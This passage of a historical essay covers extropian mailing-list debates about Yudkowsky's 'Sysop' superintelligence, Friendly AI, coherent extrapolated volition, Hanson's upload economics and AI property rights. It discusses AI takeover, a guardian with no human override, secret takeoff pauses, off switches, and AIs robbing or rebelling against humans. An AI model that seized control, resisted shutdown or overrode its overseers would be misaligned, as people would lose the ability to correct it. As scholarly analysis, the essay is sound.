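Under these rules a selfish person could have almost everything that victory would bring, except power over other people, so Yudkowsky thought that even den Otter should support a Sysop. He also argued that den Otter's uploading group would end up building one. Its members could not inspect one another's minds, so none could safely serve as judge. They would need what Yudkowsky called a peace treaty, and he thought the clever way to get one was to create a machine that divided resources equally and kept them from attacking each other. He wrote that attack might beat defense in the physical world, but not in software.

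In 2001 Yudkowsky added an argument that did not depend on den Otter's group. In the novel *Diaspora*, Greg Egan had imagined uploaded people living peacefully in many independent communities called polises. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if each new superintelligence founded its own polis. If attack is easier than defense, one aggressor can destroy everyone who does not already have strong defenses, and a long enough series of new minds will include an aggressor. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new mind has a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one is 63 percent after a hundred minds and more than 99 percent after five hundred.

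If defense is easier than attack, the aggressor can do little, but a "hell polis" becomes possible, in which rulers create and torture trillions of victims behind defenses that no one can break. The comparison with cards assumes that the peaceful minds cannot combine against an attacker. The hell polis argument does not depend on that assumption. It is also harder for a libertarian to dismiss, because Max More's principles allowed force against people who violate the persons of others, and no one could get into the polis to use it.

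Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to have no ambitions of its own. He thought people favor themselves because evolution selected individuals who did, and he wrote that an AI "does not have a pov", or point of view. In his view, it would be as likely to favor some distant quark as itself. If so, it would matter much less which human built the machine, as long as every builder gave it the same instructions.

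### "Who monitors the Sysop?"

Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop. He thought it might decide, at any time and for any reason, that it had better things to do than look after him. A flaw in its human-made design might also grow until the Sysop became dangerous, and by then nobody could stop it.

Yudkowsky replied that anyone who survived the first few hours would be safe forever. He had considered giving the programmers an override, but believed public anxiety about it would do more harm than not having one. The anxiety would have been reasonable, because whoever held the override would have held the Sysop's power, and people would again have had something to fight over. Without an override, the first design had to be good enough to work despite its flaws.

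Den Otter pointed out that a few hours could be thousands or even millions of years of the Sysop's own time. Yudkowsky answered that things would not have an infinite number of chances to go wrong. Whether his answer helps depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of failure is 10 percent on the first day and halves each day after, the total risk never exceeds 20 percent. But if a 1 percent risk remains in every century, the chance of getting through ten thousand years is only about 37 percent. A machine that finds and repairs its own faults might follow the first pattern, but the Sysop would have to keep growing to stay ahead of its citizens, and each expansion could introduce new faults.

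Den Otter also asked how people would react if a government proposed to give everyone a chip implant that monitored their behavior and corrected it whenever they tried to harm someone. He guessed that most of the list would call this a violation of fundamental rights, and he did not see why greater intelligence made it acceptable. Yudkowsky said that humans should not have such control because they are corruptible and have a terrible record. He said extropians distrusted government because it had not worked. He wrote that an all-knowing AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to start lusting after women.

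This answers someone who fears that officials would misuse the implants, but not someone who would refuse even an implant that worked perfectly. It also treats corruption as the main danger, when an incorruptible machine with a slightly wrong goal could be worse. Yudkowsky later made this point himself, warning in 2004 that an AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

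A list member who posted as sayke compared the Sysop to a theocracy, which he doubted would be stable "from a monkey point of view". Yudkowsky replied, "How fortunate that the Sysop is not a monkey." Sayke also said that people could not judge whether an inscrutable mind would become corrupt, and that they could predict only its need for resources. Yudkowsky thought this need would not endanger anyone, because the Sysop would want resources to make humans happy, and destroying humans to get them would be stupid. Yudkowsky was assuming that the Sysop would have the right goal, which was part of what sayke doubted.

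Sayke then asked what would happen if he wanted to be the peace treaty himself. Yudkowsky would not trust him, because he could not see sayke's source code and sayke was "an agent, not a tool". Yet earlier in the same message he had called the difference between an agent and a tool essentially subjective, and had said that people see the Sysop as an agent out of instinct. To rule out a human guardian, he relied on the same distinction he had to dismiss when recommending a machine. His better reason was that programmers can design a machine's motives, whereas nobody designed sayke's, though this helps only if the programmers can tell whether they have succeeded.

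An hour later Yudkowsky called on all the major extropians and their organizations to agree on the Sysop, as he thought transhumans in their position would. Sayke replied that he was trying to persuade or be persuaded, and asked who needed a consensus.

### Ownership and the way out

A year later the argument turned to property. Yudkowsky had written that people would own their computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) but control it through the Sysop. In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Gordon Worley (2001) objected that a machine would tell him what he could not do with his own computronium, even though his own nanobots had made it. He blamed most of history's problems on people who tried to control resources that belonged to others. He thought superintelligences would be clever and fast enough to make anarchy work, and he would rather live free at the risk of destruction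 than safe in a cage. He added that either would be better than the present, which he described as a cage with spikes pointing inward.

Yudkowsky answered such complaints with what he called his Standing Challenge. He asked critics for a specific example of an action that people ought to be free to take and that a Sysop would forbid. Intangible qualities, such as having nanobots fully under one's control, did not count.

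Justin Corwin asked about a game theory experiment in which he would simulate minds of roughly human intelligence, most of which would be hurt, and then delete them all. Yudkowsky said the Sysop would not allow a simulation detailed enough to create citizens, so Corwin would have to study the problem more abstractly. Robert Bradbury suggested making a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours and would be created with a memory of having agreed to it. Yudkowsky thought this was probably child abuse but allowed that some loophole might make it acceptable.

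Corwin named something the Sysop would forbid, but few people would say he *should* be able to do it. Bradbury's example does not clearly meet the challenge either, but it does show that the error message depends on difficult moral judgments, including who counts as a citizen and whether a manufactured memory amounts to consent. Yudkowsky could not say how the Sysop would make these judgments.

The challenge also leaves out Worley's complaint. A slave with a kind master may be able to do everything he wants and still object that he needs his master's permission. Yudkowsky measured freedom by the actions available to a person, but his critics also cared whether someone else could take those actions away, which no list of forbidden acts can show.

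Jim Fehlinger came closest to meeting the challenge. He reasoned that the Sysop would have to keep improving itself, possibly forever, to outthink any coalition of its clients, and that it might meanwhile change in a way nobody had foreseen. He asked whether a client could leave for a separate universe, whether two friends could leave together, and whether all the clients could agree to abandon the Sysop.

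Yudkowsky replied that nobody would program the machine to be a Sysop. It would be a benevolent superintelligence that had chosen the role and would give it up if the arrangement broke down. People could then leave in a lifeboat. He quoted the three questions at the end of his message and wrote nothing under them. A few minutes earlier he had told Corwin that a starship would not get him away from a working Sysop, because the Sysop would already control the matter in the ship and in anything he built when he arrived.

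The design faces a hard case if every citizen agrees to leave. Leaving would violate nobody's rights, so the rule against harm gives no reason to refuse. The Sysop could still refuse because someone might later create victims in a hell polis, but it would then be overruling everyone alive to protect people who did not yet exist. If it let them go, it would leave unsolved the problem that Yudkowsky had used to justify it.

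### Enlightened despots

In the summer of 2001 Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, asked on the list what stable state could exist other than a Sysop or total death. Sandberg answered on August 3 that "stable states are dead states". He compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, a ruler with absolute power who uses it for his subjects' good. He thought such rulers could not exist, because they would need accurate information about everybody's preferences.

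This was Hayek's argument against planners. It could still apply to a planner far cleverer than its subjects, because the subjects would be growing too. Sandberg therefore expected the work of monitoring them to grow without limit.

Atkins thought the Sysop needed only to match the intelligence of the most complex single being in its territory. It could store its evaluation of anything new and place copies of itself wherever society spread. He expected it to be a fairly stable overhead, like electricity or government. That holds if the Sysop can check each citizen separately, since ten times as many citizens then need ten times as much checking, and its share of all computing stays the same. But if it also has to check what any two citizens might do together, the work grows faster than the population. A thousand citizens form about 500,000 pairs and ten thousand form about 50 million, so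 ten times as many citizens need about a hundred times as much checking. Fehlinger's worry about coalitions suggests that Atkins's estimate was too low.

Copies of the guardian would also have to agree with each other. In September 2000 Eugene Leitl asked how one guardian could arbitrate between events separated by light-years, and what its parts would do if they disagreed. Yudkowsky expected them to conflict no more than computers doing arithmetic. That is plausible when the rule is clear, but less so in a case like Bradbury's, about which Yudkowsky himself was undecided.

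Sandberg's point about undecidable threats resembles Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Atkins replied that the Sysop could simulate whatever it came across and watch what happened. But even after a simulation had run harmlessly for a thousand steps, the Sysop would not know what would happen on the next one. If the invention were a mind, a detailed simulation would also create a citizen, as Yudkowsky had told Corwin.

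Atkins could have given a better reply based on the API. An operating system cannot predict everything a program will do, but it can still block the program when it tries to write to another user's memory. The Sysop could likewise wait until someone attempted a harmful act and then block it. This would work against a laser, but not against a danger that arises from many harmless steps or from physics the Sysop does not yet understand. Sandberg feared that the Sysop might run into something lethal while searching for threats, and that people would die because it had kept them from spreading out and trying different defenses. Atkins said the Sysop would warn everyone it could.

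Sandberg preferred an ever-changing society, which he called an "eternally growing selforganised critical state". The term comes from physics, where the usual example is a sandpile. As grains fall, the slopes steepen until some of the sand slides, so the pile keeps changing but never collapses for good. Most slides are small, but occasionally one involves much of the pile. Sandberg's comparison therefore includes the rare, enormous disaster that Atkins wanted to prevent. Atkins said that he would dislike even an accident that killed only 100,000 people, and that he was waiting to hear of an alternative that was not a gamble.

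Atkins compared the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. But Americans can amend their constitution and appoint the judges who interpret it, while only the Sysop could amend its own rules. Atkins did expect it to change its mind if the arrangement failed.

Sandberg also disliked the idea's effect on debate. He thought that presenting a Sysop and death as the only choices discouraged people from looking for others, and that opponents could use it to portray transhumanists as mad scientists who wanted a computer to rule the world. In his view the Sysop, like the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies altogether, appealed to people because it was easy to state. Atkins assured him that the institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months before.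 It now used the term "Transition Guide".

### "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked"

The change of name followed a change in the plan. In March 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to build a seed AI "with Sysop instructions". A year later, he told Fehlinger that the Sysop was only his prediction of what a benevolent superintelligence would choose. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he wrote that programmers did not get to decide whether the scenario was even a good idea.

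That December, Bradbury contrasted a future in which everyone could evolve as fast as they liked with one in which they depended on an overlord's favors, which he called "court politics". Yudkowsky answered that anyone who spoke of favors was assuming the Sysop might refuse them, as a tribal chief would. He said the scenario had nothing to do with the Singularity, the institute or Friendly AI (his term for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them). He told readers to "consider the Sysop Scenario junked" and "leave the Singularity blank". He was giving up on the scenario, he wrote, because a substantial minority of people, including "Extropian Elders", could not understand it.

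Yudkowsky was abandoning an explanation that had failed to persuade people, but he did not concede that his critics were right. The same morning he passed on a message to the writer Damien Broderick in which he called the Sysop "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". In it he also discussed an alternative from Worley, the Unix Scenario, in which reality itself would enforce the rules, with no conscious mind in charge. He thought people would find this less frightening, but he also thought it was less likely. He considered the difference mostly psychological, because a superintelligence's motives could be as solid and impartial as a law of physics.

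However, gravity does not depend on a programmer getting it right, and it cannot change. Yudkowsky had reassured Fehlinger that the Sysop could reconsider if its arrangement failed. A guardian that can correct its mistakes offers less certainty than a physical law, but making it as fixed as one would remove that ability.

Calling the Sysop a prediction also did little to reduce the programmers' responsibility, because people who build a machine they believe will probably take control of all matter have made a decision about who controls matter. The next day, on the SL4 list, Atkins said that the institute was not trying to build a Sysop but a mind that would choose for itself what to become. If that mind stayed Friendly, he said, it would choose only what was worth the risk. Jeff Bone called this tautological. If "Friendly" means that the machine makes good choices, a Friendly machine makes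 them by definition, but the definition doesn't specify which choices are good. Bone thought that people might never all agree on a definition of the "most perfect universe", though he still called the institute's work the best attempt available.

### A machine that could correct its makers

*Creating Friendly AI* was Yudkowsky's first long attempt to say where a machine's idea of good choices should come from. His standard for a truly perfect Friendly AI was that it would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

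He illustrated this with an imaginary planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. An AI that only obeyed its programmers would enforce their party's view. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat what its programmers told it as evidence about the right goal. It would learn that they cared about accidents, find out which side had fewer, and direct traffic there even if they had told it the opposite. It would also study the principles behind their moral judgments and recognize that they might have made mistakes in its basic design as well as its goals.

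The method works well for factual mistakes, but it is less clear what it would do when people agree on the facts but still disagree about values. Yudkowsky tried to apply it to the Sysop dispute, writing that several objections to the Sysop were "factual statements" that could lead a Friendly AI to choose many independent civilizations instead. One of these objections was that it is morally unacceptable to impose any single moral rule on everyone. Counting accidents could not settle that question, and if all the programmers shared a prejudice about it, their testimony would be poor evidence for correcting that prejudice.

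The design also let the machine decide how much power to take. Yudkowsky expected it to race to superintelligence and the greatest material power it could get, and he approved because he assumed that power corrupts only humans. He proposed some human checks for the takeoff. An AI that usually made 1,000 improvements to itself in a day would stop and call its programmers if it reached 50,000 without their approval, and would go into stasis at 51,000. The pause had to be short enough that careless rivals would not overtake the project. He also wanted it kept secret unless the public had become used to the idea of a Singularity, because he feared a global panic. He advised any project in the middle of a takeoff to call the institute's adviser on Friendliness, who should then tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky. A few people could therefore oversee the takeoff without the public's knowledge,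 under a plan meant to prevent anyone from seizing the future.

### Asking what humanity would want

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up longer together and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act on these wishes only where they agreed.

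Yudkowsky gave the example of a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it is there. The diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but his *volition* is box B, which he would choose if he knew what was inside. The AI would use models of people's minds to work out what humanity would choose on moral questions if people knew more. A strong and settled wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.

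Yudkowsky meant all this only as a starting point, which he called the initial dynamic. Its main task was to find out what humanity would like to replace it with. Two days after writing the essay, he declared it obsolete because he had confused this starting point with a description of a pleasant world to live in.

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid "hijacking the destiny of humankind". He called AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more votes than anyone else. He also wanted to give people no reason to fight over the first AI. If every project would consult all of humanity in the same way, then *v* equals *w* in the earlier formula for the value of being first, and it no longer matters who wins.

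To test this, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a superintelligence and humble enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew doing the same work. He would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that he could accept and that would still rescue him from his errors. Yudkowsky thought they would tell him to consult a wiser version of himself and to include the whole world, and that they should then follow the same advice.

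The argument is ingenious, but it works best for people who expect the rest of humanity to agree with them eventually. The terrorists in Yudkowsky's example accept the plan because they believe that everyone would accept Islam after enough reflection. A group that expected to remain a minority would have less reason to accept it. Yudkowsky also left out projects run by people who wanted to rule the world, and he said he did not know whether even the cautious projects that remained would have anything left to fight over.

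Yudkowsky himself gave an example in which such a minority would have a reason to fight. He admitted that if 80 percent of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He refused to rule this out in advance, because programmers who adjusted the method to get the result they wanted would be taking over the world. A questioner who realized that he was "a pure libertarian" was uncomfortable with this and wanted minorities to have power over themselves, but not over anyone else. Yudkowsky replied that building this in would impose libertarianism on humankind. He also argued that a collective system could later choose to become individualist, but an individualist system could never be undone, so any mistake in its rules would last forever.

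That asymmetry is less certain than Yudkowsky made it sound. A majority with power over everyone may never choose to give it up, and free individuals can agree to pool their power. But he had identified a real dilemma. The Sysop was meant to protect each person from everyone else, and that protection depended on its designers' belief in individual rights. Once he took away the designers' right to decide, that protection was no longer guaranteed. He thought humanity would probably adopt a bill of rights, but that if he wrote down ten rights himself, at least three would be wrong.

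Much of the method was also missing. According to the LessWrong Wiki, its main problems are that it is difficult to implement and that human values may not converge. Corwin's experiment was relevant here too, because a model of a person detailed enough to predict their wishes might itself be a person. Yudkowsky hoped that rougher models would be enough, but worried that they might bias the result. His later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the approach only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI such complicated goals.

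The essay also did not explain how anyone would make rival projects adopt the plan. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to take over the world before governments could react.

Yudkowsky considered a Last Judge in case the method worked as designed and still went wrong. The judge would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky wrote that "steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He recognized that people could still steer by pressing the off switch until they saw a future they liked, and he suggested a limit of about three tries. The programmers would count the tries and appoint the judge.

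## Markets, property and a world of uploads: the libertarian answer

Libertarian extropians hoped that nobody would need a Sysop or a Last Judge. They expected many people and machines to advance at the same time, each owning what it made and trading for what it lacked. Competition, they thought, would then spread the benefits without a guardian or a government.

In *Order Without Orderers*, More wanted governments to stop restricting experiments with transformative technology and suggested dismantling the US Food and Drug Administration as a start. People could then alter themselves as they pleased, as long as they did not interfere with anyone else's development. Because they would try different things, they would make different discoveries, and trade would give them a reason to share these. People could eventually move to space habitats whose residents shared their politics, religion or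 preferred type of body.

Libertarians also expected competition to make luxuries cheap, as it had with mobile phones in Sweden. When someone on the list asked in 1997 how a person could be poor and rich at once, another member suggested listing the things an ordinary person owned that Augustus or Montezuma could not have had.

In 1996 More conceded that markets might not choose the best result, but he thought their results "better than will be chosen by any other known system". He saw no way to tell what a good result was except through individuals' free contracts. If free contracts are the only test of a good result, it is very hard to fault the market, even when some people have nothing to contract with.

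Bell wanted competing private courts and insurers to protect property. His model was Anglo-Saxon England, where groups of ten or twelve kinsmen or neighbors guaranteed one another's good behavior and paid the fines of any member who broke the law. Each group therefore watched its members and expelled persistent offenders, and nobody would deal with a person who had no group. Max More expected computer networks to make such exclusion more effective, because a cheat could no longer escape his record by moving to another town.

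### A society of trading minds

Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, a Russian-born computer scientist, wanted minds to work like markets. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he wrote that his ideal future would be like "a free-market Society of Mind", drawing on Marvin Minsky's description of a mind as a society of many simple agents. Its agents would have different goals and coordinate without coercion, and safeguards would keep the whole in balance. He contrasted this with a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", after the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs everyone it meets.

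More's essay had described a simple version of the idea, in which computer programs would bid for memory and disk space and pay more when demand was high. Each program would own its data and methods, so others could use its services without altering its code. In Chislenko's more elaborate "hypereconomy", agents would supplement ordinary prices, which are single numbers, with information about how useful a thing was in different situations, and higher-level agents would decide who owned which knowledge. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, gave the example of a shopping agent that might buy its owner some lettuce and also options on lettuce, while other agents paid for advice about where to get advice.

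A mind made of independent traders would struggle to act as a single conqueror, so Chislenko's society was a real alternative to the Sysop. But he did not say what would stop the most successful agents from buying up the rest. An agent with nothing to sell would also have no place in a market. Goertzel recalled that Chislenko, who was always kind in person, once told him half-jokingly that air should have a price and that people who could not pay should suffocate.

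### When workers can copy themselves

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out in much more detail how a market might treat people who could not compete. He assumed that AI would be very hard to design, so computers as powerful as a brain would arrive before anyone knew how to program one to think. People could still copy a brain without understanding it, just as a programmer can move old software to a new machine without knowing how it works. An upload would need no childhood or schooling, and investors could make money by paying to create more of them.

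Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. She might agree if she thought the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. If wages were well above that level, the copy could even borrow the price of its brain and body and repay the loan from its earnings.

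Each copy adds a lawyer to the market and pushes wages down. An upload who reasons this way keeps making copies until wages reach the lowest income she will accept, and Hanson thought a few such uploads would be enough to lower wages across the profession. Many of the original lawyers would lose their work even though there were more lawyers than ever. A large fraction of the new lawyers would be copies of the same upload.

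Selection would then push wages lower still. Uploads who valued life even when it was hard would multiply and come to outnumber those who insisted on comfort. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with the most "extreme and pliable values", since they were the most likely to repay. Hanson expected selection to favor whatever brought the highest long-term return rather than reckless copying, because a family that spent too much on copies would run out of money. Attitudes to death would change too. An upload might make a copy for a risky venture and, if the venture failed, regard the copy's end as little worse than forgetting a drunken party.

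Hanson nevertheless thought almost everyone could gain, because total wealth would rise. If ordinary people owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads, much of the uploads' wages would reach them through loan repayments. "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer," he wrote. He advised readers to spread their assets across mutual funds, real estate and other investments, and to look for ways to trade part of their future wages for such assets. Those who could not do this should consider saving more. He recommended the same preparation in case AI came before uploads.

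He opposed laws against uploading or copying. Like Vinge and Drexler, he doubted that a ban would do more than delay the technology, and he argued that delay would increase inequality. If uploading began only after computers had become very cheap, the first few dozen uploads could run fast, gain years of experience and fill almost every kind of job with billions of copies before anyone else caught up. If voters insisted on action, he preferred a tax on uploads and copies, with the proceeds going to those who would otherwise lose. He admitted in a note that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

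### Why wages might rise before they fall

Machines had mostly raised wages in the past, and *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) explains why they could also lower them. Machines help workers in other jobs but compete with workers who do the same job. Suppose a delivery firm employs route planners and drivers. A computer that plans better routes makes a driver's hour more valuable, but if a computer can drive, no firm will pay a driver much more than that computer costs.

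Hanson ranked all jobs by people's advantage over computers. As computers get cheaper, they take over jobs one by one, and each step raises the value of the work people still do. Wages fall only when the share of jobs left to people shrinks faster than output per person grows. Wages can therefore rise for a long time before they collapse, and a long rise is not evidence that no collapse will follow.

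His simplest model uses a standard equation for an economy's output, Y:

Y = AL<sup>α</sup>K<sup>β</sup>M<sup>γ</sup>, with L = H + U

A is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital. L is labor, the sum of human workers (H) and machines intelligent enough to replace them (U). Each exponent is roughly the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent, so 1 percent more labor raises output by about α percent.

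At first intelligent machines cost too much to use, so U is zero and wages rise with output per person. Once the machines are cheap enough to compete, a worker can earn only what a machine must earn to cover interest and its loss of value. For example, if interest is 50 percent a year and computer prices halve every two years, a machine that costs 1,000 and does one person's work must earn about 850 a year. Two years later the same machine costs 500 and must earn only about 425, so the human wage also halves.

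The economy grows much faster because factories can add workers as quickly as they can build machines. With Hanson's sample figures, annual growth rises from 4.3 percent to 45 percent, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. He considered this estimate conservative because he assumed that faster growth would not speed up invention.

Hanson allowed one important exception: rich people might specifically want human waiters or nurses, and if such jobs kept a constant share of the economy, wages could rise as it grew. In his example, these jobs keep a fifth of labor's former share, and output doubles every 27 months. More generally, the average wage is labor's share of output divided among workers, so it can rise even under nearly full automation if output grows faster than that share shrinks. Otherwise, wages fall in Hanson's model because machines replace people completely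 and keep getting cheaper.

### Who gains when wages collapse

These figures are illustrative, do not come from Hanson, and are measured in purchasing power. A worker earns 100 a day, but an upload that can do the same job costs 10 a day to run, so competition lowers the wage to 10. A worker without capital is left with that 10, while one who also had 10 a day from capital ends with 210 if returns rise twentyfold, 10 in wages and 200 from capital. The table adds other cases.

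| Daily income from capital before | Total income before | Total after, if returns rise fivefold | Total after, if returns rise twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 105 | 35 | 110 |
| 10 | 110 | 60 | 210 |
| 100 | 200 | 510 | 2,010 |

If returns rise twentyfold, anyone who earns about 5 a day or more from capital comes out ahead, so a person would not have to be rich to gain. If returns rise only fivefold, a person who earns 10 a day from capital loses almost half their income. Hanson's sample figures fit the twentyfold case. Income from a fixed share of all capital would take six to seven years to rise twentyfold, and wages would fall to a tenth in about the same time.

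### People who own nothing

The top row of the table shows the obvious objection to the libertarian position. A reader of the economics site Econlib pointed out in 2011 that wages would fall to what a robot needs to survive, probably less than a human needs. A person whose food and shelter cost 30 a day could not live on a wage of 10.

Hanson measured wages in goods, so the fall he predicted already accounts for the lower prices that libertarians could cite in reply. Some things, such as legal advice, would become much cheaper than the average. Food and housing might not, because they need land and energy, and billions of uploads would bid for both.

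Hanson's advice to diversify is a better reply. A worker can sell a tenth of her future wages for shares at a reasonable price while people are unsure whether uploads will come, but nobody will pay much for those wages after uploads arrive. The plan suits a professional with savings and some warning, but it does little for a child or for someone who already spends everything on rent and food. In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) assumed that only capitalists and skilled workers save. In their model automation is "good for growth and bad for equality". Hanson's hopeful case requires much wider ownership than that.

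The remaining reply is that a very rich society could afford to be generous. In the twentyfold case, one person from the bottom row could raise someone else's income from 10 a day to 30 by giving up 1 percent of their own. But nothing in the market ensures that anyone would do this. Goertzel complained that extropians wrote so little about how wealth would reach the poor that he wondered how seriously they took the idea. Hanson did consider a tax, though he doubted that politicians would manage to identify the losers.

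### Would the strong respect the property of the weak?

Anyone who lives on investments depends on other people to honor them. In 1994 Hanson asked what would happen if uploads refused to repay their loans and seized everything else too. He compared this to short people deciding to kill all the tall people. They might succeed, but they have reasons not to try, since blond people could be next and some of their best friends are tall. He thought violence was more common between groups that lived apart, so he wanted uploads to live, work and trade among ordinary people. He also warned against taxing uploads especially heavily, which limits how large the tax he had offered as a compromise could be.

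In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to offer and mostly needs the locals to respect property. If the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves, they would have their own reasons to uphold it. Many readers still expected extermination, and Hanson repeated his point about short people in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he also wrote that he thought contracts between generations would be easier and safer than trying to prove that machines would always have benign values.

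Hanson's argument is strongest when humans own little and many powerful minds share the world. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that total wealth is 100 and humans own 2 of it. If the uploads rob them, there is a 10 percent chance that the uploads will then turn on one another and destroy half of everything. The uploads would gain 2 but lose 5 on average, so they are better off leaving humans alone. If humans owned 20, the uploads would gain by robbing them. A single mind with no rivals risks no such conflict, so it would gain by taking even the 2.

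The comparison with height has a weakness too. Killing the tall would frighten nearly everyone because no clear line separates tall people from short ones. Uploads are clearly distinct from humans, so they could rob all humans without threatening each other. Hanson's own forecast also makes friendship between the two groups difficult. He described uploads 7 millimeters tall who might move 260 times faster than humans and live by the billion in one high-rise. An hour's conversation with a human would feel like almost eleven days to such an upload.

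Not everybody on the list expected property to survive. Emlyn O'Regan argued in May 1999 that the Singularity must leave ideas of property and free markets "in tatters". Another member replied that the system had worked for four and a half billion years. That is poor evidence for property, since for most of that time living things competed through predation. O'Regan's own answer was that lasting a long time did not make the system right.

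Bell's history of English law gives a more serious reason for doubt: the strong protector to whom the weak turned became the state over several centuries. Weak victims often could not make powerful offenders appear in court, so they asked the king for help, and he gave it in return for a surcharge on the fine. Kings found this profitable and gradually claimed the right to keep the peace everywhere. Rival courts, which depended on trust, could not match the kings' tax subsidies or force. By Bell's account, Henry II resolved his quarrel with the church over jurisdiction by having Archbishop Thomas Becket killed.

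Bell answered that private law had never disappeared. Merchants still relied on it in international trade, and American arbitrators received about 90,000 cases in 1989. These examples show that private courts can be quick and popular, but most of their customers were also subject to a state. The examples do not show that such courts could restrain a party stronger than all of them.

Later writers have given the argument for property a better foundation. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to argue that, by default, humans and AIs would each do best by disabling the other. Giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue could change this by making a long series of small trades worth more than a war. Guive Assadi makes a related case in *The case for AI property rights*, though he accepts that AIs with some goals would rebel anyway. In the AXRP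 interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he discusses why AIs might fear that their own property would be taken next.

That fear fixes the weakness in Hanson's comparison. If each generation of machines expects a better one to replace it, it has a reason to protect obsolete owners, because it will soon be one of them. But a mind that expected neither rivals nor successors would have no such reason, and den Otter and Yudkowsky had been arguing about such a mind.

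### Can competition itself concentrate wealth?

Hanson's example of a contract lawyer shows how a fair contest might leave one family of copies with most of the work in a profession. Hanson thought some families might decide centrally how many copies to make, to control prices. A libertarian can reply that rivals would limit its prices. If such a family asks 15 a day for work that the second-best family will do for 11, customers will switch. Its members might also be individually poor, since they would have chosen to be many rather than rich. Even so, a million copies acting together could be powerful however little each owns, and Hanson saw that they would strain the principle of "one man, one vote".

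Fast growth can also concentrate wealth without any monopoly. Two people might start with equal capital, with one reinvesting 90 percent of the returns and the other reinvesting 50 percent. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the first is about one and a half times as rich as the second after twenty years. If it earns 50 percent, the first is about nineteen times as rich. Hanson accepted such an outcome, and he told people who did not want to be copied many times to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

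A libertarian sees no injustice in falling behind in this way, because nobody has robbed a person whose income doubles while a neighbor's rises tenfold. That is a good answer if the complaint is about comfort, but the gap matters more if people can buy law. Hal Finney told the list in 1997 that under private law the market would set the price of living by each rule, and that libertarian rules might be prohibitively expensive where most people despised them. Bell had quoted the economist David Friedman's view that people will pay far more to be left alone than anyone will pay to push them around. This is plausible between people of similar means. But if someone with 210 a day spends it all on protection, someone with 2,010 can match that with about a tenth of their income.

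Hanson's *Law as a Regulated Private Good* proposed a compromise in which private firms would choose, judge and enforce the law, and a central government would apply antitrust rules to stop them from colluding on a scale that could lead to war and tyranny. This deals with the danger more directly than relying on competition to last on its own, but it brings back the central authority that many extropians had hoped to do without. The regulator would have to be stronger than any alliance of firms or copies it might need to break up, and stay stronger while the economy doubled every 18 months.

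## Democratic transhumanists and the demand for shared benefits

Some transhumanists hoped to do without a central authority, but others thought elected governments should regulate enhancement technologies and help people pay for them. In the late 1990s, this second group gained an organization that accepted their views.

Bostrom says he and the British utilitarian philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes 2002) credits Bostrom alone and gives the year as 1997. James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, had become the association's secretary by the time he revised the paper, so he was not a neutral observer. He writes that European transhumanists were much less keen than the Americans on anarcho-capitalism, the view that private firms should replace the state.

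Bostrom and several dozen collaborators began drafting the Transhumanist Declaration in 1998. The seven-point Declaration says that people have a moral right to enhance themselves if they wish, and warns that a war or disaster involving advanced technology might wipe out intelligent life. It calls for forums for rational debate and "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". It supports the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones, and does not endorse any political party.

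The Declaration never mentions democracy, though Hughes took its line about responsible decisions as support for democracy. Yudkowsky's Sysop could also implement responsible decisions. Max More and other leading extropians contributed to the documents, and they could easily accept such loose wording.

### Would only the rich benefit?

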